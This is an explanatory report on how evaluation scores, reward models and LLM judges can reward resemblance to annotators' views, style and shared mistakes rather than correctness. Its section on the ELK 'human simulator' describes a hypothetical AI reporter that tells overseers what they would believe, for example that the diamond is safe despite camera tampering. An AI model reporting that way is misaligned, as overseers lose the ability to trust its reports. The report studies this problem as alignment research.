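# How far evaluation scores reward resembling the people who wrote the labels

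## What gold labels, preference data and reward models are

Developers mostly measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring a system's output on each one. The rule usually compares the output with something that an annotator, an exam board or another AI model wrote earlier. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, where an output scores only if it is identical to the stored answer.

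A score built this way can rise because a system gets more things right or because it shares the background, style or mistakes of the people who wrote the answers. How much of a score comes from that resemblance is an empirical question, and understanding the evidence requires knowing how the labels are made.

### From a test item to a score

A dataset for detecting toxic comments might include the forum reply "Of course you'd think that, you people always do." The dataset's makers first recruit a group of annotators, called the annotator pool, who may be crowdworkers from an online marketplace, contractors, experts or volunteers. The makers write guidelines that define "toxic" and discuss some borderline cases. Careful teams also run a pilot, train the annotators, and revise the guidelines if the first batches of labels are inconsistent.

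Suppose five annotators read the comment, and three mark it toxic while two do not. Combining their labels into one is called adjudication. A majority vote would give "toxic", but a senior annotator could decide instead, or a statistical model could weight each annotator's label by their estimated reliability. The result is the gold label, which the dataset treats as the right answer. If the gold label is "toxic", a system that outputs "toxic" gets a point and a system that outputs "not toxic" gets none, even though two of the five annotators agreed with it.

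A system's accuracy against gold is the share of items on which it matches the gold label. The word "accuracy" implies that the gold labels are correct. "Agreement score" is the neutral term for any score that counts matches with the gold labels, whether or not those labels are correct. If the makers had hired five other people, the vote might have gone two to three against that label, and the same output would have scored zero. A pool effect is a change in a label or score that comes from swapping one annotator pool for another.

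For items that need more than a one-word label, the makers store a reference answer (a full answer, translation or program written in advance). The scoring rule compares the system's output with this reference, sometimes giving partial credit.

Published datasets often leave out the details of this process. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets, 298 of which used people to label or write the data. Only 18% of those 298 mentioned training the annotators. Where adjudication applied, 34% of publications used majority voting, 14% used manual curation, and 46% did not report the method clearly or at all. Label provenance (the record of who or what wrote a label, under which instructions, and how several labels became one) is therefore incomplete for nearly half of these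 datasets. Reporting is probably worse in general, since the sample leans towards popular datasets from leading conferences, and Klie and colleagues call their own figures optimistic.

### Agreement between annotators

When several people label the same items independently, the makers can compute inter-annotator agreement, the degree to which those people chose the same labels. Simple percentages mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Two people who both mark nearly everything "not toxic" will agree most of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

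$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of items on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose two annotators label 100 comments. Both mark 10 as toxic and 80 as not toxic. They disagree on the other 10, with each annotator marking 5 as toxic that the other does not. Observed agreement is 0.90. Each annotator used "toxic" 15% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. A program that labels every comment "not toxic" would agree with the first annotator on 85 of the 100 comments, but its kappa would be zero.

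It is harder to say whether 0.61 is good. On a widely copied scale from 1977, it counts as "substantial" agreement, but Klie and colleagues point out that such boundaries are arbitrary and have no theoretical foundation. About half of the publications with human annotators reported some agreement figure, often without interpreting it, and some described values below 0.3 as reasonable.

A more basic limit is that kappa corrects only for the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators misread the guidelines in the same way, their shared errors count as agreement and raise kappa. Agreement is evidence that a labelling process is repeatable, which good labels require, but a repeatable process can still produce wrong labels.

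Only 18% of the publications with human annotators estimated an error rate for their labels, and the reported rates averaged 8.27%, with a median of 6%. Many of these estimates rest on small samples. The TACRED team inspected 300 items from its dataset of relations between people, organisations and other entities named in text, and put the error rate at around 6.7%. Other researchers later checked every item and found a rate of 23.9%. The best check available is a verified subset, which is a sample of items whose correct answers someone has established by a method independent of the original annotators.

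### Preference pairs, reward models and LLM judges

Much of what people ask a chatbot has no single right answer to store. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models from human choices, gives the example of two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. "Which poem is better?" has no right answer, unlike "Who is the president of the United States?" Developers therefore collect people's comparisons of responses.

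Suppose a user asks why it is warmer in summer, and a model writes two answers. An annotator sees them side by side and marks a preference, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so rules out ties. Developers commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer the annotator chose. A preference dataset is a collection of answer pairs labelled this way.

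As Lambert notes, the chosen answer is only better than the alternative on the screen, and every answer in a comparison may be wrong. For example, two answers might both say that summer happens because the Earth is closer to the sun, when the actual cause is the tilt of the Earth's axis. The annotator still picks one, perhaps the more clearly written one, and the dataset records it as "chosen".

A reward model is trained on a preference dataset to score answers. Developers usually build one by taking a language model and adding a small final layer that produces a single score. Training then adjusts the model so that the chosen answer in each pair tends to score above the rejected one. The trained model can score answers no annotator has seen. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several candidate answers, or as the reward signal when they train another model. The annotators' tastes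 can therefore pass from the pairs into the reward model, and from there into the model that users talk to. Developers often test the reward model itself with another agreement score, the share of held-out pairs it ranks the way the annotators did.

Human comparisons are expensive, so many developers have a language model, called an LLM judge, compare the answers instead. Lambert reprints the instructions for one used in MT-Bench, a chat benchmark. The judge must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, disregard the order and length of the answers, and finish with a verdict of A, B or a tie. The designers evidently expected order and length to affect the verdict, which they may still do despite the instruction.

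Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% used an LLM judge for at least some of their scoring, compared with 13.0% that used human ratings. Developers also use judges' verdicts to build new preference datasets, in which case a single model may replace a pool of annotators.

### What "correct" can mean

How much any of this matters depends on the task, because "correct" does not mean the same thing everywhere.

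Some tasks have a checkable answer. A sum has one total, a program passes its tests or fails them, and a photograph shows a cat or a dog. For these tasks, "correct" means true or working, whatever the annotators believed. The gold label is a claim about a fact, and it can be false. When it is, the scoring rewards systems that match the error and penalizes systems that give the true answer.

In other tasks, experts judge something that only later events could settle, such as which line of research will succeed. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built such a benchmark from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, all written by a language model. A system is scored on how often it prefers the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Four researchers scored each set of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared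 each preference with the other pair's scores, so persuasion within a pair could not by itself raise the agreement figure. Estimated agreement was 53% before discussion, and 68% afterwards among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale raised it to 77%. The best model scored 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

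Those steps made the labels more consistent, but they could not show whether the preferred proposals would have produced better research, which is presumably what anyone choosing between proposals wants to know. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores research judgement by results instead. A model decides which experiments to run, a second, fixed model carries them out, and the score depends on how well the finished product does on a hidden test set. Twenty-four human experts also worked on the tasks under the same budgets. The best model matched the score of the best expert attempt with less than half the computing time (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37).

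The contrast with TASTE can't be attributed to the scoring method alone, because the tasks also differ. Choosing between written proposals is a different skill from steering a series of experiments, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks for their quick feedback and easy verification. Still, a model can do better than the experts on an outcome score, whereas on TASTE a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

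In other tasks, the label records an opinion. Whether a comment is offensive, or which of two goldfish poems people like more, depends on who is asked. A company that moderates a forum, for example, may want to predict what its members find offensive. For these tasks, a correct output is an accurate report of what some population thinks, so matching that population's opinion is a legitimate goal. The choice of population still needs justifying, as does the assumption that the annotators resemble it.

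Majority voting works badly for such tasks. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) distinguishes prescriptive labelling, where the guidelines enforce one interpretation, from descriptive labelling, where the aim is to measure how legitimate judgements vary. Many makers of datasets on subjective matters collect varied judgements, reduce them to one label by majority vote and present the result as objective truth. The hard label "toxic" for the forum comment omits the disagreement of two people in five, which a soft label of 0.6 would preserve.

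Even a soft label does not explain why annotators disagree. The simplest statistical model of labelling assumes that each item has one true value, which annotators report with some noise. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) relaxes this assumption by giving each annotator their own value for each item, which is the label that person believes to be right. Two annotators can then disagree because they hold different views, or because one was tired and expressed a view carelessly. Collecting more labels averages out the carelessness but not the difference in views. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) stresses that both can be present in the same data. Either one can produce the same three-to-two vote.

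Real items often mix these cases. Part of the answer to the question about summer can be checked, but an annotator comparing two answers also responds to tone, length and clarity, and the dataset stores a single preference that combines all of these with correctness.

### How often benchmarks justify their scores

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about what the test is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the concept for tests of traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly, and it also applies to benchmarks presented as measures of "reasoning" or "harmlessness".

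For the review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts read benchmark articles published at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles included an argument that the benchmark was a valid measure. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, and about a third compared their results with a human baseline.

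An article needed little justification to count towards the 53.4%. Some merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones did, and giving a reason is much weaker than testing whether a score rewards resemblance to the labellers. An article that gives no justification may still describe a sound benchmark. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and its own figures depend on experts' labels. One expert coded most of the articles, and on the 46 that two experts coded, their agreement corrected for chance averaged 0.524. The broad picture should still hold, but the exact percentages may be off.

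Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers who use human raters describe the raters' demographics and choose metrics that keep the variation in subjective labels.

### Three ways to resemble a labeller

A system can gain points by sharing its labellers' views. If the annotators consider a sarcastic remark about a politician harmless and the system does too, its answer is marked correct, though another pool of annotators might have voted the other way. A benchmark for an opinion task is meant to measure this agreement, provided the pool represents the right population, but the agreement should earn no credit on a task whose answers can be checked.

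An answer can share the annotators' style. Annotators may favour answers that are long, confident or neatly laid out, or that read like something they would have written. An experimenter can isolate this effect by rewriting an explanation of summer as a bulleted list with the same content and having both versions scored. Any difference in score is due to style. Some of that difference may be deserved, since a clear layout helps readers, but it is not evidence that the explanation is right.

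A model can also share the annotators' mistakes. Annotators who believe that the Earth is closer to the sun in summer will tend to prefer an answer that repeats this, and a model that picked up the same misconception from its training text will get credit for it. A mistake that annotators make in the same direction is a shared error, and majority voting is much less effective against shared errors than against independent ones. If five annotators each have an independent 20% chance of getting a yes-or-no item wrong, a majority vote is wrong only about 6% of the time, and adding annotators lowers the figure further. If most of the pool learned the same wrong explanation at school, adding annotators from that pool makes the vote look more decisive without correcting the error.

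## Why an agreement score cannot separate truth from imitation

Suppose 90% of the gold labels in a benchmark of yes-or-no questions are correct. Model A answers 95% of the questions correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels. Model B has learned to imitate the labellers, and it matches 97% of the correct labels and 97% of the incorrect ones.

Model A is right 95% of the time, and the labels are right 90% of the time. With only two possible answers, A agrees with the label when both are right (0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855) and when both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005), so its agreement score is 86%. Model B's agreement score is 97%. B is right when it copies a correct label (0.97 × 0.90 = 0.873) or departs from a wrong one (0.03 × 0.10 = 0.003), which is 87.6% of the time. B therefore scores 11 points higher than A, although it is right 7.4 percentage points less often.

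### When the ranking flips

The result depends on the label error rate, $e$. A's score is $0.95 - 0.90e$ and B's true accuracy is $0.97 - 0.94e$, while A's true accuracy and B's score don't change with $e$.

| Label error rate | A's score | B's score | A's true accuracy | B's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 95.0% | 97.0% |
| 2% | 93.2% | 97.0% | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 97.0% | 95.0% | 92.3% |
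| 10% | 86.0% | 97.0% | 95.0% | 87.6% |
| 20% | 77.0% | 97.0% | 95.0% | 78.2% |

B scores higher in every row, but it is right more often only while the label error rate is below 0.02/0.94, or about 2.1%. Above that rate, additional label errors increase B's lead in score while B falls further behind in how often it is right. In Klie and colleagues' review, the median error rate among dataset makers who estimated one was 6%. At that rate, B would score 7.4 points higher while being right 3.6 points less often.

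Two quantities determine any model's score on a test like this. Let $r$ be the share of correctly labelled items that the model gets right, and $s$ the share of mislabelled items on which it repeats the label's mistake. Then

$$\text{score} = (1-e)\,r + e\,s, \qquad \text{accuracy} = (1-e)\,r + e\,(1-s).$$

The benchmark reports only the score. Even if $e$ is known, there is one equation with two unknowns, so different mixtures of skill and imitation give the same score. Measuring $s$ requires a verified subset that shows which labels are wrong.

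Subtracting one equation from the other gives $e(2s-1)$, so a score can differ from the true accuracy by at most the label error rate. A lead of more than twice that rate therefore reflects a real difference in accuracy on those items. With 1% of labels wrong, a five-point lead is large enough, but with 10% wrong, even B's 11-point lead can be spurious.

A model that is always right scores $1-e$, so a model can score higher only by reproducing some of the wrong labels. B scored 97% against labels that are 90% correct, so it reproduced at least 70% of the wrong ones.

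### Random mistakes and shared ones

Model B is an extreme case. A model that has never seen the test labels can reproduce only mistakes that follow a pattern, such as people saying that the Earth is closer to the sun in summer. It can't predict that an annotator will click the wrong button on item 412.

If all the label errors are random slips, every model is in A's position. A model with true accuracy $a$ scores $e + (1-2e)a$, where $e$ is the fraction of labels that are wrong. With 10% of labels wrong, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 85% of the time scores 78%. Every model that beats guessing loses points, and a ten-point gap shrinks to eight, but given enough items the models still rank in the same order.

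Shared errors can change the order, because they favour whichever model repeats them.

Evaluators of medical tests face the same problem when they judge a new test against an older, imperfect one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which the older test detects 50% of typhoid cases and the new one detects 80%. If the two tests miss patients independently, the comparison correctly gives 80% for the new test. If they tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to detect 96%. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* states that reference errors independent of a classifier's own errors commonly make it look worse than it is, while strongly correlated ones make it look better.

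Statisticians have formulas for correcting accuracy figures when the reference is imperfect. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several of them on simulated data with correlated errors. All performed poorly because they assume the errors are independent.

### Merging several annotators' labels

One could try to remove the errors earlier by merging several people's labels with a more sophisticated method than majority vote. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the classic method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate how often different observers made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the true answers.

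Their model gives each item a hidden true label $y$ and each annotator $m$ a table of error rates, $A_m(k \mid y)$, the chance that this annotator writes $k$ when the truth is $y$. If $d_y$ is how common label $y$ is overall, the probability of each candidate truth is

$$P(y \mid k_1, \dots, k_M) \;\propto\; d_y \prod_{m=1}^{M} A_m(k_m \mid y).$$

The algorithm starts from a rough guess at the labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each annotator's error rates against that guess. It then recomputes the labels, giving reliable annotators more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

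*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that multiplying the terms is valid only if annotators err independently given the truth. Suppose five annotators are each right 80% of the time, and three say that the Earth is closer to the sun in summer while two deny it. Each vote multiplies the odds of its answer by four, so the odds that the claim is true are 64 to 16, or an 80% chance. But if the three had the same teacher and always answer alike, they amount to one vote, and the odds become 4 to 16, or a 20% chance. The algorithm will tend to make this worse, because three annotators who always agree look extremely reliable and the two dissenters look careless.

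*Max-MIG* (2019) describes the same failure among junior experts who all took advice from one senior expert. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that simple voting can do better than the more elaborate method when labelers fall into two groups, each expert on one type of item and ignorant of the other type.

LLM judges can share so many errors that a large panel is equivalent to only a few independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation $\rho$, the panel is equivalent to about $k / (1 + (k-1)\rho)$ independent judges. Here $\rho$ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they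 were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% and a plain majority vote 72.0%, though the method did slightly better on another of Kohli's datasets. Some of the judges' "errors" may be the human majority's mistakes, since the study counts any disagreement with that majority as an error.

More accurate judges do not necessarily make more independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges on pairs of answers with known labels. Three leading models from different companies averaged 92% accuracy and five smaller open models averaged 66%, but the leading models' errors were more correlated (0.56 versus 0.20).

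*CARE*, by Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), tries to remove the shared part with a better statistical model. It explains judges' scores through several hidden factors, one for quality and others for influences such as a common taste for long answers. The method cut error by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks. But it still has to identify which factor is quality, and by default it picks the one behind the strongest shared variation. If the judges' strongest common trait is a preference for long answers, the method will mistake that preference for quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples where the default may fail, which again requires trusted labels.

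Each labeller's answer can be written as the truth plus an error. Adding any quantity to the truth and subtracting it from every labeller's error leaves all the labels unchanged. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) uses this to show that disagreements among labellers reveal how their errors differ but never the error they have in common. No method of merging the labels can recover that common error without a further assumption.

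### Preferences when groups disagree

With preference data, annotators can disagree without anyone being mistaken. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score $u$ and turns the difference between two scores into a probability of being chosen:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an option that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula treats all annotators as judging by the same set of scores, with random error.

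*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what happens when annotators' choices depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects those choices but is missing from the reward model's input. The annotator's identity is usually part of it. The paper's example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the users have high incomes and would rather see something else, while the other 20% want the information.

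Annotators then choose the answer without the grant information 80% of the time, and the reward model scores that answer higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points. Suppose the information is worth 10 units to a low-income student and −1 unit to a high-income student, who finds it annoying. Including it would gain 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per user on average, but the reward model gives the answer without it a higher score because the comparisons don't record how much each choice mattered.

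This reward model agrees with 80% of held-out choices, the best any model could do without information about who is choosing. It is also wrong about every low-income user, and would score 20% in a pool with the proportions reversed.

With more than two answers, a reward model can score one answer above another that most people prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given enough data on randomly chosen pairs, a reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that uses each answer's average chance of beating the others. Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 60 to 40, but A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 70%, because everyone puts B above C. The reward model therefore scores B above A, but it would score A above B if the developers had left C out.

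They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit to users from comparisons alone. The ordering is correct when the hidden influences act like independent, identically distributed noise on every answer, which is the equivalent in preference data of random label errors.

Their experiment used a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The researchers then tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful response out of a chatbot. A reward model trained on the helpfulness choices preferred the harmful response to a safe one in 52.4% of cases, and one trained on the harmlessness choices did so in 3.7%. Training on both gave 25.1%. A version that predicted a range of scores for each answer, and ranked answers by the low end of that range, reduced this to 13.4%. This method works because the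 two sets of raters disagree, so it would not detect a mistake that all annotators share.

### The human simulator

Training pushes a model towards whatever matches the labels, so the ambiguity in a test score carries over into what the model learns. Christiano, Cotra and Xu give the best-known version of this argument in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault, using a model that predicts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences end with a thief tampering with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. The model must represent the tampering in some form to predict that picture correctly.

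The developers add a component, the reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on human answers, using cases simple enough for people to judge. Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A "direct translator" translates the predictor's information into human terms, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would say. The two give identical answers on every case that people judge correctly, so the training data cannot favour either. They differ on the hard cases, where the simulator reports that the diamond is safe because a person would think so.

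If the human labels contain mistakes, the simulator scores higher than the truthful model instead of tying with it, because it reproduces those mistakes. Model B beat Model A for the same reason.

Christiano and colleagues consider labelling mistakes the more manageable half of the problem. Developers could penalize only answers that a person is confident are wrong, train a second AI to point out possible errors in the human judgment, or recheck the few labels that most influence the result. If training already favoured the direct translator, it could also tolerate a few errors. But it may not tolerate many. If 10,000 examples are enough to teach honest reporting, the error rate has to be well below one in 10,000. They note that others, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, have emphasized the mistakes more.

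They worry more about the tie that remains even with perfect labels. One proposal for breaking it was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a simulator uses that state as a source of random numbers, so that its answers vary without reporting anything true.

This shows only that a simulator could emerge. Christiano and colleagues were looking for methods that work in the worst case, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would find.

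### Do trained models copy their labellers' mistakes?

The experimental evidence comes mainly from weak-to-strong training, in which a small model serves as the fallible labeller. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They scored the larger model on a scale from 0%, the small model's performance, to 100%, the performance of a large model trained on correct labels. A large model that imitated the small one perfectly would score 0%.

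The students almost always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap. An extra training term that rewarded the student for trusting its own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. Larger students also repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, so a strong model does not have to end up simulating its labeller.

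The students still repeated some of the supervisor's errors. In many cases they agreed with the supervisor more often than it was right, which, by the ceiling described earlier, is possible only if they copied errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to fit the supervisor's mistakes. The task closest to this report's subject was predicting the human preferences used to train ChatGPT's reward model, and there students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. The "correct" labels in that task were also human choices, so the experiment could not show whether a student had avoided the annotators' errors.

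Later theory helps to explain the pattern. Li and Cai show that, in a simple class of linear models, a student inherits only the supervisor errors it can represent. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average error is the same in two settings, but the student's error is twice as large in one as in the other. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other explanations from earlier work, such as greater student capacity, stronger constraints during training, or stopping training before the student absorbs the errors. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) likewise find that, when data are plentiful, a student corrects its supervisor's labels early in training but can get worse if training continues too long.

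This is only partly reassuring about human labels. Burns and colleagues warn that their large models may have had no existing representation of a small model's errors, whereas future models will probably represent human behaviour very well. The wrong explanation of summer, for example, appears many times in a language model's training data. If student models inherit the errors they can represent, they are especially likely to inherit common human misconceptions.

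An agreement score also would not show whether a student had avoided repeating its labeller's errors. Burns and colleagues could see the improvement only because they had the correct answers. On the language tasks, they also compared stopping training when the student best matched the weak labels with stopping when it best matched the correct answers. Stopping by the correct answers recovered 10 percentage points more of the gap.

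## How much labels depend on the annotator's background

An agreement score can depend on who wrote the labels only if other people would have labeled the same items differently. Researchers test this by giving the same items to annotators whose backgrounds are known. Most of this work is about offensive language and chatbot safety, because people often disagree about both and several public datasets in these areas keep every annotator's label.

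### Attitudes and identity in toxicity ratings

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 US crowdworkers how offensive and how racist they found 15 short posts. Five posts were anti-Black (one began "Where is white history month?"), five were in African American English, and five contained swearwords. The crowdworkers then filled in questionnaires about their beliefs and identity.

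Annotators' scores on a scale of racist beliefs best predicted their average ratings of the anti-Black posts, correlating at −0.51 with offensiveness ratings and −0.57 with racism ratings. Conservative politics correlated at −0.37 and −0.44. The annotators' race mattered much less. Black annotators rated the posts' offensiveness at 3.85 out of 5 on average and White annotators at 3.59, and their racism ratings did not differ significantly. Although conservatives tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist, they tended to rate the posts in African American English as more toxic.

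The high correlation with racist beliefs is partly expected, because the questionnaire and the rating partly measure the same opinion. The scale includes denial that racial inequality exists, and a person who denies it exists is unlikely to see racism in a complaint about white history month. Even so, a dataset maker who balances the annotator pool by race alone will miss most of this variation.

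A second experiment, with 173 annotators, 571 posts and six ratings per post, was closer to ordinary dataset building. For anti-Black posts, Sap and colleagues reported significant or nearly significant associations only with three attitude scales, and none with race, gender or politics.

*NLPositionality* (2023) uses the term "design bias" for researchers' choices, including who annotates, that make a dataset or model work better for some populations than for others. To study such differences in chatbot safety, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 US raters each judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. They aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four ethnic categories, and later removed 19 raters for careless work. Since every rater judged the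 same conversations, differences between the groups' ratings could not result from some groups having seen worse ones.

The dataset paper concludes that some traits matter more than others, but it mainly compares agreement within groups and does not give one effect size per trait. Those comparisons also depend on the measure. Latine raters agreed with one another most on a standard reliability statistic, but White raters did on two other measures. The remaining 104 raters work out to fewer than nine people per group, and small groups give imprecise estimates. In one model from *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), the interval for a single combination of traits ran from −3.8 to 3.1, so the effect could go in either direction.

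### Why a real group difference can predict so little

In the first experiment by Sap and colleagues, Black participants' offensiveness ratings were on average 0.30 standard deviations higher than White participants' (Cohen's d = 0.30). If ratings in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black participant will give a higher average rating than a randomly chosen White participant about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

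The gap is still statistically significant. A significance test calculates how often a gap this large would appear by chance if the groups did not differ, and it detects smaller gaps as the sample grows. With ten times as many participants, the p-value would be tiny, but knowing a person's race would be no more useful for guessing their rating.

The share of variance explained, $R^2$, measures how useful it is:

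$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{variance left after prediction}}{\text{total variance}}$$

With one predictor, $R^2$ is the square of the correlation. The racist-beliefs scale therefore explains about 33% of the variance in people's average racism ratings, while a gap of 0.30 standard deviations between two groups of equal size explains about 2%. Both figures are for averages over five posts. Single ratings are noisier, so the same traits would explain a smaller share of their variance.

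### Fifty ratings from one person

Much of the early evidence for demographic effects comes from POPQUORN, a dataset that Pei and Jurgens (2023) describe in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* They recruited 1,484 people in samples that matched the US population by sex, age and race. In the offensiveness task, 262 people each rated about 50 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Black annotators rated the same comments 0.29 points more offensive than White annotators, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points more offensive than the youngest group. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly.

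Whether the racial and age differences are significant depends on how the model treats repeated ratings by one person. A model for such data can take the form

$$y_{ij} = \mu + \beta x_j + a_j + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is person $j$'s rating of comment $i$, $\mu$ is the overall average, and $\beta$ is the effect of belonging to group $x_j$. The random intercept $b_i$ allows some comments to be more offensive than others, the random intercept $a_j$ allows some people to be stricter than others, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains. Ratings are nested within annotators, who each give many, and within comments. This design is called crossed because neither grouping sits inside the other.

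Pei and Jurgens included $b_i$ but not $a_j$, so their model treated 50 ratings from one strict person as 50 independent pieces of evidence about that person's group. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, refitted the model with both terms. The estimated difference between Black and Asian annotators (the comparison group) barely changed, from 0.183 to 0.187 points, but its standard error rose from 0.045 to 0.160 and its p-value from below 0.0001 to 0.24. None of the demographic effects that were significant in the original model remained significant.

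One person's ratings are correlated, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent ratings, as do the verdicts of Kohli's nine LLM judges. The standard error grew by a factor of 3.6, which implies that 50 ratings from one person provide only about as much evidence as four independent ratings when comparing groups.

The refitted model has too little data to distinguish no difference between the groups from a moderate one. The 95% interval for the difference between Black and Asian annotators runs from about −0.13 to 0.50, and half a point would be a substantial gap on a five-point scale.

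Pei and Jurgens also found that White annotators' average scores correlated at 0.66 with labels another team had collected earlier for the same comments, compared with about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators. They inferred that the earlier annotators were probably mostly White. That may be true, but a sample matched to the US population contains far more White people, so their averages are less noisy, which alone would raise the correlation.

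### How much of the variation background explains

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) did include both random intercepts. The researchers analysed 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, each of which six people had labelled as sexist or not. Dropping rare demographic groups left about 650 annotators.

The model estimates odds ratios, which divide one group's odds of giving a "sexist" label by another's. The odds are the probability of that label divided by the probability of the other label. Relative to White annotators, the odds ratio was 5.50 for Black annotators and 0.46 for Latino annotators. It was 0.06 for annotators living in Africa relative to those in Europe, and 0.63 for people with only a high-school education relative to those with a bachelor's degree. Gender and age had no significant effect,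 but both effects were highly significant in a simpler model without random intercepts, as in the original POPQUORN analysis.

The effect of an odds ratio of 5.50 depends on the tweet. If a White annotator has a 50% chance of calling a tweet sexist, an otherwise similar Black annotator has an 85% chance. If the White annotator's chance is 0.3%, the Black annotator's is still under 2%. Most of the variation in labels is between tweets, and many tweets are so clear that multiplying the odds by five rarely changes the label.

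The estimate for Black annotators is also hard to interpret separately from the estimate for Africa. For a Black annotator living in Africa, the model multiplies the two ratios, which gives odds about 0.3 times those of a White European. If many of the Black annotators lived in Africa, there were few people whose labels could help separate the two effects.

Mohammadi and colleagues attribute about 8% of the variance to demographics, but their own figures show that this 8% is residual variance. They estimate variances of 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for annotators and 0.30 for language, and a logistic model adds a fixed residual variance of about 3.29. Tweets therefore account for 79% of the total, annotators for 13%, the residual for 8% and language for under 1%. These figures still support their broader conclusion that the text matters far more than the annotator.

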